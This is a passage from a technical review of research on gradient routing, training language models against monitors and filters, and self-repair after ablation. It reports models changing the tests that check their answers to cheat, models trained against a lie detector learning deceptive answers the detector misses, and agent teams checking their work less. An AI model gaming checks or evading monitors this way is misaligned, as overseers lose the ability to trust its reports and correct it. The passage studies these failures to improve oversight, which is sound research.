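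Absorption requires the region to be active when the model processes the unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which gives each kind of text its own expert. In the DEMix model, only the labelled forest stories passed through the expert they later removed. The other expert had to learn from the unlabelled ones, so deleting the forest expert did not remove the ability.

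In a larger language model, absorption spread to related words. Cloud and colleagues routed the gradient for the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed the gradients for those words.

### Later tests of absorption

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much of the unwanted ability leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to a small region. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled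 Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest they tested in this experiment had 64 million weights.

Shilov and colleagues also measured the gradients directly. With routing switched off, Spanish text produced much larger updates than English text in the region reserved for Spanish, relative to the size of the weights there. This is evidence for absorption. But in the rest of the network, the two languages produced updates of similar size. The researchers suggest that the direction of these updates may matter as well as their size.

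The approach also works in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion weights and gave subjects such as virology and cybersecurity their own removable modules. They measured each removal by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same performance on that subject. When they labelled only half the data for a smaller model, the figure was 0.60 after removing modules, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on filtered data. The modules therefore held much of the knowledge from unlabelled text that filtering left in the model. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

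Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found less support for absorption. They used routing in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs, to confine *reward hacking*, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In small exploratory experiments, gradients did not separate clearly between the removable part and the rest, although they had in Shilov and colleagues' model.

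Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations for the success of routing. A model that already earns a reward with one trick is unlikely to try others, so the rest of the network may never be trained on them. And if the removable part already makes an unlabelled trick likely, an example of that trick produces smaller updates throughout the network. Neither explanation requires the updates to concentrate in the removable part, so the effect seen after removal is better established than its cause.

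### Removal as evidence of reliance

If a model loses an ability when researchers delete a region, it must have relied on that region for the ability, but it may have used the region for much else too. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to one region of a model with 700 million weights, then deleted the region. The loss rose by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had used the region for far more than virology. They then trained the model briefly on web text and two virology examples, after which the remaining increase was 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for web text. This difference is better evidence that the region had held knowledge of virology than the increases measured right after deletion.

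Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles with two adapters attached. The model could cheat by changing the test that checked its answers. In one version, called routing, a monitor decided which examples would update only the removable adapter. After that adapter was deleted, the model cheated on 1.6% of puzzles, compared with 4.7% before this training. In the control, every example updated both adapters. The model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles after one adapter was deleted, so the other had learned to cheat too. An ability can therefore survive the removal of a component that contributed to it if training also let the rest of the network learn it.

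The speed of relearning can show whether an ability is absent or only suppressed. Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then trained it on biology again. It took 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's level, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology or related subjects. When they used a standard method to suppress biology in a finished model, the knowledge returned within 50 steps. The first model's remaining weights had evidently kept little that could speed up relearning.

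Roland and colleagues varied a module's contribution from zero to full strength instead of only removing it. As the contribution increased, the model's ability in the module's subject returned to normal, while its performance on general text stayed the same. This shows more precisely than a single deletion that the model relied on the module for that subject and little else.

The same reasoning applies to a correct routine such as a calculator, although designers want the network to stay dependent on it. Llama could already add before Dietz and Klakow gave it a calculator, so removing the calculator would not be a clean test. It would be better to train two models from scratch, one with a calculator and one without, and then disable the calculator. If the first model were then much worse at arithmetic than the second, the calculator would have kept the first from learning a way around it.

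## Training with a monitor or filter in place

Where a monitor's output goes during training largely determines whether the network comes to depend on the monitor. Suppose a detector flags probable falsehoods in a chatbot's answers.

The developers can pass the detector's result back to the model, which then revises its answer. The detector is then a source of information, as the calculator was, and training strengthens any weights that use it well, which directly encourages the model to depend on it. If the detector is usually right, little error remains to train the model to recognise falsehoods by itself, as happens with any route that already works.

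Developers can instead turn the detector's verdict into a score that training rewards or penalises. The model can't read the score while it writes, so it can't rely on the score. Training reinforces whatever scores well, whether that is a more truthful answer or a falsehood that the detector misses.

Another option is to leave training alone and use the detector outside the model as a *filter* that blocks flagged answers. The detector's verdict is then not part of any loss, so the filter provides no gradient and doesn't change the weights. A filter that already runs during training also adds nothing to the loss, but the model then learns under conditions in which its worst answers have no consequences.

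### Preference learning with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a detector that affects only the score. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with some background, a question about it, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that the background contradicts. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

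The detector is a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, for which they assumed a careful and expensive reviewer. For the rest, they simulated a cheap reviewer who likes deceptive answers, but who passes any answer the detector flags to the careful one. The resulting ratings R were:

- 2 for a deceptive answer that the detector missed;
- 1 for a truthful answer;
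- −1 for a deceptive answer that the detector flagged.

In each pair, the truthful answer won with probability

exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_deceptive))

A deceptive response that went unflagged therefore beat the truthful one 73% of the time. For a flagged response, this formula gives about 12%, although the paper reports 5%.

If the detector flags a fraction q of deceptive answers, their average rating is 2 − 3q, which is below the truthful answer's rating of 1 whenever q is above one third. At every setting discussed here, a model that deceived indiscriminately would have scored worse than an honest one.

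Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO, the model writes eight answers of its own to each question, and a reward model trained on the preferences scores them. GRPO maximises

J = R − β·D(π, π₀)

where D measures how far the trained model π has drifted from a reference model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions. The third column follows from the formula for the preferences.

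| Method | Deceptive answers flagged in labelling | Pairs in which the deceptive answer wins | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

GRPO produced mostly honest models when the detector was sensitive. When the detector flagged fewer than roughly 70% of deceptive answers, the share of deceptive answers jumped to over 85%. In those runs, the models had learned to give deceptive answers that the detector mostly missed. With DPO, the share of deceptive answers rose gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed under 25% at realistic settings. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since a model that learns only from prewritten answers, as in DPO, has less chance to discover what scores well.

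The strength of the drift penalty, β, mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that flagged about 70% of deceptive answers, GRPO models deceived about 90% of the time when β was below 0.05, and this rate fell towards zero as β increased. With a detector that flagged about 90%, β made much less difference. The reference model was fairly honest, so a strong penalty kept the trained model close to honest behaviour even when the detector missed deceptive answers.

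Training therefore produced honest models when the detector caught over 90% of deceptive answers, when the training used fixed pairs, or when the model was kept close to an honest reference model. The finished models were tested without the detector, so the honest ones did not need it to stay honest.

It is uncertain how far these conditions carry over to larger systems. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights all became honest when the detector caught more than 90% of deceptive answers. But when Cundy and Gleave used GRPO with a reward model trained on the true ratings, they needed a more sensitive detector to get an honest result, and larger models may learn the ratings just as well. They also point out that developers of reasoning models now use very small values of β.

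A detector can also be too sensitive. When every flagged answer got the low rating without review, the share of deceptive answers rose again at the most sensitive settings, where the detector also flagged many honest answers. These results are preliminary, and one outlier model accounts for much of the rise.

### Whether probes stay accurate as rewards

A probe may stop being a good monitor once its scores have been used in training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, measured this on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They used a probe to select the least and most toxic replies, then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer the less toxic one. For comparison, they also selected replies with an ordinary text classifier instead of the probe.

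They then checked the probes used in training, probes held out from training, and new probes fitted to the trained model. The scores are AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What picked the replies | Toxic replies afterwards | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
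| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training with the probes reduced toxicity, and the probes stayed accurate. Probe accuracy fell most when the training signal came from the text classifier, even though the classifier did not use the activations. A drop in probe accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the model learned to evade the probe, because training without any probe can have the same effect.

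Wehner and Fritz also tried putting the probe directly into the loss:

L = L_text + λp

where p is the probability of toxicity according to the probe. Here the gradient passes through the probe into the model's activations. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, or to 35% with the penalty. The training probes ended slightly less accurate than after ordinary fine-tuning (0.942–0.958 against 0.974), while newly fitted ones did as well as before. Each experiment used one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the differences between 11%, 14% and 15% amount to a few replies.

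A larger test used reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B to deal with its own hallucinations. Their system works in four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. The system asks the model, in a separate context, to keep, withdraw or correct each suspect claim.
3. Further probes score the withdrawal or correction, and the model itself judges whether the text is readable and on topic.
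4. Training reinforces the versions that score well.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. Afterwards, Prasad and colleagues ran the same probes on the trained model's activations and used them to choose the best of 32 attempts. The success rates were almost the same as with the frozen copy. Gemini, a separate model with web search, graded the results, so they don't rest only on the probes' scores. The trained model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, so it had not simply become vaguer.

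Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy and the extra checks on the text. The frozen copy can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's lie detector also read the original model's activations, and some of their models still became deceptive. The studies differ in many other ways, including the starting incentive. Cundy and Gleave's simulated reviewer favoured deception, while nothing in Prasad and colleagues' reward favoured a false correction over a true one. Prasad and colleagues also trained for only 360 steps, and they accept that longer training could change the outcome.

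A probe can still rank cases well but give the wrong verdicts. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) followed a probe through reinforcement learning that can teach a model to bluff. The probe distinguishes problems with a derivable answer from those without one, and the training did not use it. In ten runs where honesty collapsed, the probe's AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99. But its average score for underivable problems had shifted to between +2 and +13, where any score above zero means "derivable". Derivable problems scored +22 to +27, so a higher cutoff would have separated the two again. Training can therefore make a probe's old cutoff useless even when it doesn't use the probe, and anyone who keeps using the probe has to recalibrate it.

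The question is open for some newer detectors. Cooney, Africa and Irving evaluated four lie detectors in *Did you lie?* (June 2026) but did not train any models directly against them. They call such training an important next step.

### Removing a filter after training

Preventative steering removes a component that pushed the model towards unwanted behaviour. A filter instead restrains such behaviour, so the one-number model predicts the reverse problem, that the weights learn no restraint if the filter supplies all of it during training. Researchers have tested this directly, but in games and robotics.

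Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. At each step, the agent picks a square that should contain one of its units. On the largest map, usually only two of the 576 squares do. A mask gives every invalid square a probability of practically zero, which also removes its gradient. For example, suppose an agent has four equally likely actions, the third is masked, and the first earns a reward. The gradient on the four scores is

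(0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

so the third score doesn't move, and the agent learns nothing about whether that action is valid. Huang and Ontañón then switched the mask off. They also trained agents that never had a mask and at most lost points for invalid choices.

| Map | Return with mask | Mask removed | Best agent trained without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
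| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

The agents depended on the mask. On the 16 × 16 map, they chose an invalid square about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. But on every map except the smallest, they still did far better than agents that had to learn on their own which choices were valid. A network can therefore come to depend on a component and still do better than it would have without it.

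When a robot's policy (the network that chooses its actions) proposes an unsafe command, a safety filter substitutes the nearest safe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse a side effect they call action aliasing. If a robot near a wall may approach it at a speed of at most 1, commands of 1.1 and 5 both become 1 and earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward that 5 was worse. Passing the gradient back through the filter doesn't help, because the filter's output is the same however large the violation, which makes that part of the gradient zero.

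Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots with such a filter in place and then removed it. Three robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles. The reward penalised collisions, but the filter prevented them, so the penalty almost never applied. The table gives the share of test runs with a collision without the filter, including runs with 16 robots and two obstacles, a setup that none of the policies had trained on.

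| How the policy learned | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| From the commands it proposed | 98.3% | 100% |
| From the commands the filter allowed | 8.0% | 100% |
| From its proposals, plus the filter's answers in near-collisions | 0% | 13.0% |
| From allowed commands, plus the filter's answers in near-collisions | 0% | 7.0% |
| Only from the filter's answers | 0% | 2.0% |

The first policy reached every goal with three robots, so it had learned the task and lacked only what the filter did for it. The second policy was trained with the same filter but learned from the corrected commands, and it had far fewer collisions, so the filter's presence does not alone determine what a policy learns. The second policy still failed in crowds, because the filter had kept it away from the situations in which it would have needed to learn caution.

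Gadipudi and colleagues solved this by generating artificial near-collisions, asking the filter what it would do, and training the policy to copy the answer. They wanted the network to learn its own way of doing the filter's job, which is exactly what the designers of a calculator might want to prevent. They also derived a measure of how far it had succeeded. For robots whose commands set their velocity, suppose the policy never breaks the filter's constraint by more than ν. The robot then never enters its safety margin by more than

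ν / α

where α is a setting of the filter, no matter how long it runs. A smaller ν means that the policy needs the filter less.

A simpler remedy is to add a penalty, so that the filter also serves as a score. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, warn that a policy trained with only a filter may never internalise the constraint. They added a reward term for commands that satisfy the constraint, and their humanoid robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without the filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues tried this approach in simulation, a single robot collided in at most 4% of runs, but groups of three collided in 3% to 67%, depending on the setting.

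An agent's dependence on its filter matters little if the filter stays on after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that an agent may grow dependent on its filter but assumes that the filter remains in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can ignore safety in training and still reach the best performance the safety constraints allow. The proof requires a filter that prevents every violation, restricts the policy as little as possible and stays in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains policies to choose actions that a permanent filter seldom has to override.

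No known published experiment has trained a language model behind an outside filter and then removed the filter. In the nearest result, from Prasad and colleagues, the trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when a monitor was running and corrections were inserted into the text, but only 10% less with the monitor off. Most of the benefit therefore needed the monitor, though the original model also improved by roughly 30% with the same monitor. If training had taught the model to leave fact-checking to the monitor, it should have hallucinated more than the original when the monitor was off, but it hallucinated less. However, the training rewarded corrections and not first drafts, so it gave the model little reason to become careless in its drafts.

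### Less checking when others are present

A model might also check less because another checker is there, with no change to its weights. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of nine that all ran on the same model. Their evidence concerns behaviour in use, so it can't show what a model would learn if it trained with a checker in place.

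In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals. In the teams, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different agent.

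Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In the Mythos Preview transcripts, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice.

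Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of the difference these three behaviours could explain. The table shows the increase in the share of cases caught compared with an ordinary team, averaged over the models, before and after they accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
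| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

Statistically, reduced checking thus accounts for most of the single agent's advantage. The researchers didn't vary checking by itself, so runs with more checking may have differed in other ways. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

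The cause may also be the narrow assignments rather than the presence of other agents. An agent told to write one module is following instructions when it leaves the rest alone. In the version of these experiments closest to a supplied check, other agents or the manager reviewed each piece of work before accepting it. Review did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, and letting it change any part, worked better for most of the models. A swap test on the reviewers' verdicts could show whether the agents were relying on them.

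## Ablation studies of trained language models: backups and self-repair

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents behaved differently in teams than alone, although their weights were the same. Similarly, in self-repair, components of a single language model behave differently after an ablation. Researchers have measured self-repair in trained models that were not given any routines, and they did not retrain the models after removing parts of them. The results can show that a trained model has backup ways to reach an answer, but not that training leads a model to avoid a component that its designers supply.

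### The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes such sentences. They measured its performance by the *margin*, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The margin was positive for 99.3% of their sentences. The heads they identified work in three steps:

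1. Some heads detect that one name, John, occurs twice.
2. Other heads use this to turn later heads' attention away from John.
3. Three *name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed the identity of the names. The margin fell by only 5%, though it should have collapsed if no other heads copied the name. Other heads now had a strong influence on the output, and they called the eight strongest of these *backup name movers*.

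*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal with zero ablation and examined the backups in more detail. The table uses each head's direct contribution, the amount its output adds to the margin, excluding any effect through later components.

| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Margin of the intact model | 2.57 |
| Margin without the three name movers | 2.29 |
| Backups' direct contribution in the intact model | 0.57 |
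| Backups' direct contribution without the name movers | 1.68 |
| Further fall in the margin if the backups cannot respond | 0.57 |

The margin fell by 0.28, or 11%, while the backups' contribution roughly tripled. For the last row, the experimenters removed the name movers but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell further, which shows that the backups' response supported the answer. This further fall was only about half as large as the rise in the backups' contribution, probably because other components responded in turn. About two thirds of the original margin remained, so the backups' increased contribution was only one of the reasons the model still favored the right name.

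Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each alone. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two groups contributed independently. If either group could fully replace the other, removing just one would do almost no damage and the ratio would be very large. The two groups therefore overlap, but only partly. The response was also specific to the name movers, since the same backups did not compensate when the experimenters removed other sets of three heads, even though those removals did similar damage.

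Wang and colleagues found that the eight backup heads already behaved in various ways in the intact model, although the word "backup" suggests that they do nothing until needed. Four resembled name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses and copied the second "John".

Two further heads, called negative heads, lower the score of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the stronger one, head 10.7, on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a second "love". Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love" and lowering that word's score, making "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for about 77% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

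Such a head can produce self-repair without taking over another head's function. The name movers normally raise the score of "Mary", and the negative heads respond by lowering it. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they subtract less and the margin partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in all the later heads and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name once ablation stops the name movers from copying it.

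### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout had caused the backups, since it favors networks that still work without any one part. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. Their prompts came from a set of 1,209 facts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

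They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to the score of the leading answer if everything else stays fixed. Since the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate it by applying the model's final readout to that layer's output alone. The *total effect* is the change in the score when they ablate the layer and let all the later layers respond. Their protocol had four steps:

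1. Run the model on a prompt and record every layer's direct effect on the most probable next token.
2. Replace one layer's output with its output on another prompt, and repeat this with 15 different prompts.
3. Record the direct effects of the later layers again.
4. Add up the changes in those later layers to get the compensation.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. If a layer adds 2 to the score of "baseball" and removing it lowers the score by only 0.6, the later layers made up 1.4, or 70%. McGrath and colleagues estimated that later layers restored roughly this share after ablations in the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest.

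Some of the compensation came from attention. Ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. The rest came from late MLPs, which lower the score of the leading answer in the intact model. When an attention block no longer raised that score, these MLPs lowered it less, much as the negative heads do in GPT-2.

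Attention did more of the compensating after ablations in early layers, but by layer 23 of 32 the MLPs did almost all of it. At that layer, the direct effect of the ablated attention block predicted 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. Much of the Hydra effect in later layers therefore comes from the MLPs damping less, and less of it than the name suggests comes from other heads replacing the ablated ones.

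### Single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and used one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed one attention head at a time and ran the models on ordinary text. They tested GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion weights. For most models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They concentrated on the 2% of tokens to which each head contributed most.

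They measured self-repair as

repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed some repair, but removing them still lowered the score on average. The amount of repair varied greatly between heads and even between tokens for the same head. It ranged from none to more than the head's own contribution, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with a sizeable direct effect, that effect hardly predicted the result of removing them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

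#### Rescaling by the normalisation layer

Just before the final readout, a normalisation layer divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to S′ and everything left in the stream is scaled up. If no other component responds, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

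Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The score falls by less than half of what the head contributed, although no other component has taken over the head's work.

The size of this effect depends on the ablation method. For one head in the smallest Pythia model Rushing and Nanda studied, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and every token with zero ablation. They estimate that rescaling typically makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough figure because they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

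#### Neurons that stop erasing

Their other mechanism is the reduced damping that McGrath and colleagues had found in whole MLPs. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3. The definition above counts the remaining 0.7 as repair, although the neuron has only stopped subtracting it.

Rushing and Nanda traced much of this response to a few neurons at a time. After they removed one particular head from Llama 7B, the most responsive of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. Which neurons responded depended on the text. In a Pythia model, the neuron that most often ranked among the ten strongest responders did so on only 16% of the tokens they examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposing directions, so their changes largely cancelled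 out.

The rescaling result made Rushing and Nanda doubt their original assumption that models have learned to repair themselves. Some apparent repair may result only from the unnatural activations that ablation produces.

### Counterweights that act before any ablation

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed a more unified explanation, in which ablation only releases opposition that was already present. They tested this by varying the signal in steps. A single ablation wouldn't be enough because it compares only two states, in which a component that switches on after a loss may look the same as one that always responds in proportion to the signal.

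They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the models' margin for the correct verdict.

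#### The dose and the law

Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

m − (λ/2)Δ, with m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

where λ is the dose. For example, suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, λ = 1 leaves it at 6. λ = 0 sets it to 4, halfway between the two, which gives no information about the verdict. λ = −1 sets it to 2, so it now signals "false".

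An ordinary ablation also corresponds to a point on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose which one. Setting the neuron in the example to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses and amplifies the signal, and λ = 2 on the false statement, which only amplifies it. The signal isn't removed in either case. Researchers studying self-repair may therefore have used very different values of λ without knowing it.

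At each dose, they measured the contribution E of a later component. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, in a model whose core they had modified in the same way, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive E means that the component supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They found that E approximately follows a straight line:

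E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is the component's contribution when the core carries no information. The slope, γ, measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through this component. A component with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes the signal on, and one with a negative slope is a *counterweight*. The table applies the fitted lines to one counterweight in each model, for true statements.

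| Model | Slope γ | E, signal intact (λ = 1) | E, signal removed (λ = 0) | E, signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Gemma | −0.73 | −1.06 | −0.33 | +0.40 |
| Qwen | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.78 | −0.62 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −0.80 | −0.40 | About 0 |

All four neurons still oppose the correct verdict when the signal is removed, but less strongly. The Llama and Gemma neurons begin to support it only when the signal points the wrong way. The lines are approximations. The Gemma neuron, for example, actually contributed −1.42 in the intact model.

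#### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core could influence. Each direction is a neuron or another fixed pattern in the weights that writes to the residual stream. They chose directions whose weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "wrong". Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed significance.

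They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict E at doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions captured between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A component's slope also tended to be steeper when the weights it uses to read the residual stream were better aligned with what the core writes (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82). Versions of the models from before instruction tuning showed the same response.

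Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three audited neurons. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's findings, because replacing a core neuron's value does not necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm, whereas deleting an attention head usually does.

They then tested the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. They took the two name movers in layer 9 as the core and varied the core's output between its value on a sentence and its value on the same sentence with the two names swapped. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where this change can reach them.

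| Role of the head | Heads within reach | Follow the law | Slopes of those that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | 2 | 1 | −0.886 |
| Third name mover | 1 | 1 | −0.055 |
| Backup | 7 | 5 | −0.127 to −0.018 |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues had already identified as a suppressor, had by far the steepest slope. The other negative head's response was nonlinear because it received the signal largely through 10.7, and it became nearly linear when Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 as well. Two of the backup heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

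The law has several limits, most of which Ahmad and colleagues state. The main evidence comes from one kind of true-or-false question, read at a single token. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays reflects how they chose the directions, so it may not hold for the models as a whole. The straight lines fit only while the signal lies between intact and fully reversed, and beyond that the response levels off. Within this range, a curve through the same three points predicted the intermediate doses better than the straight line, so the evidence that the response is smooth is stronger than the evidence that it is exactly linear.

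The GPT-2 result also depends somewhat on the analysis. When the lines were refitted without the measurements from the intact model, two of the reachable heads no longer passed the test, and one head that the change can't reach passed. With different reference values, all ten passed.

### Are the backups counterweights too?

A counterweight needs only a negative slope, so it doesn't have to oppose the answer in the intact model. For example, a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing while the signal is intact and 0.5 once the signal is gone. Most people would call this component a dormant backup, but it also follows the law and counts as a counterweight.

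In GPT-2, the eight backups together contributed 0.57 towards the right name before anyone removed the name movers, so as a group they were not pushing against the answer. The idea of a standing opposition to the answer describes the negative heads well, but the backups less so. The name movers were suppressing the backups, as McDougall and colleagues' work on attention also suggests. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence that this dependence exists in the intact model and that ablation doesn't create it.

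The law would not cover a strictly dormant backup, which does nothing until the signal falls below some threshold. Its contribution would be flat at first and then rise, so a straight line would fit it badly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* constructs a model with such a backup and proves that, while the main component works, no score based on the backup's own activation, gradient or ablation effect can distinguish it from a useless component. The nearly straight responses of five GPT-2 backups are evidence against a sharp threshold in those heads. The other two could have a threshold that this test didn't reach, because it altered two name movers and left the third free to respond.

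The test could also miss a backup that responds to something other than the choice of name. The dose changes only the difference between the two names, so anything the name movers write in both cases, such as a sign that some name has been copied, stays the same at every dose. McDougall and colleagues found that the backups responded mostly to parts of the name movers' output that don't directly raise the name's score, but they did not identify what those parts represent. A sign that some name has been copied can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' mean ablation should have preserved it and the backups still responded.

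### How much of the repair is relaxed suppression?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of repair on the same name-completion task. They start with the direct contribution D of the heads they remove, and then account for the loss H that reaches the margin:

H = D − R − B − N

R is the amount by which known suppression heads relax, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, removing the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name led to a total repair of 0.97. Relaxed suppression (R) accounted for 0.32, the other components (B) for 0.51, and normalisation (N) for about 0.14.

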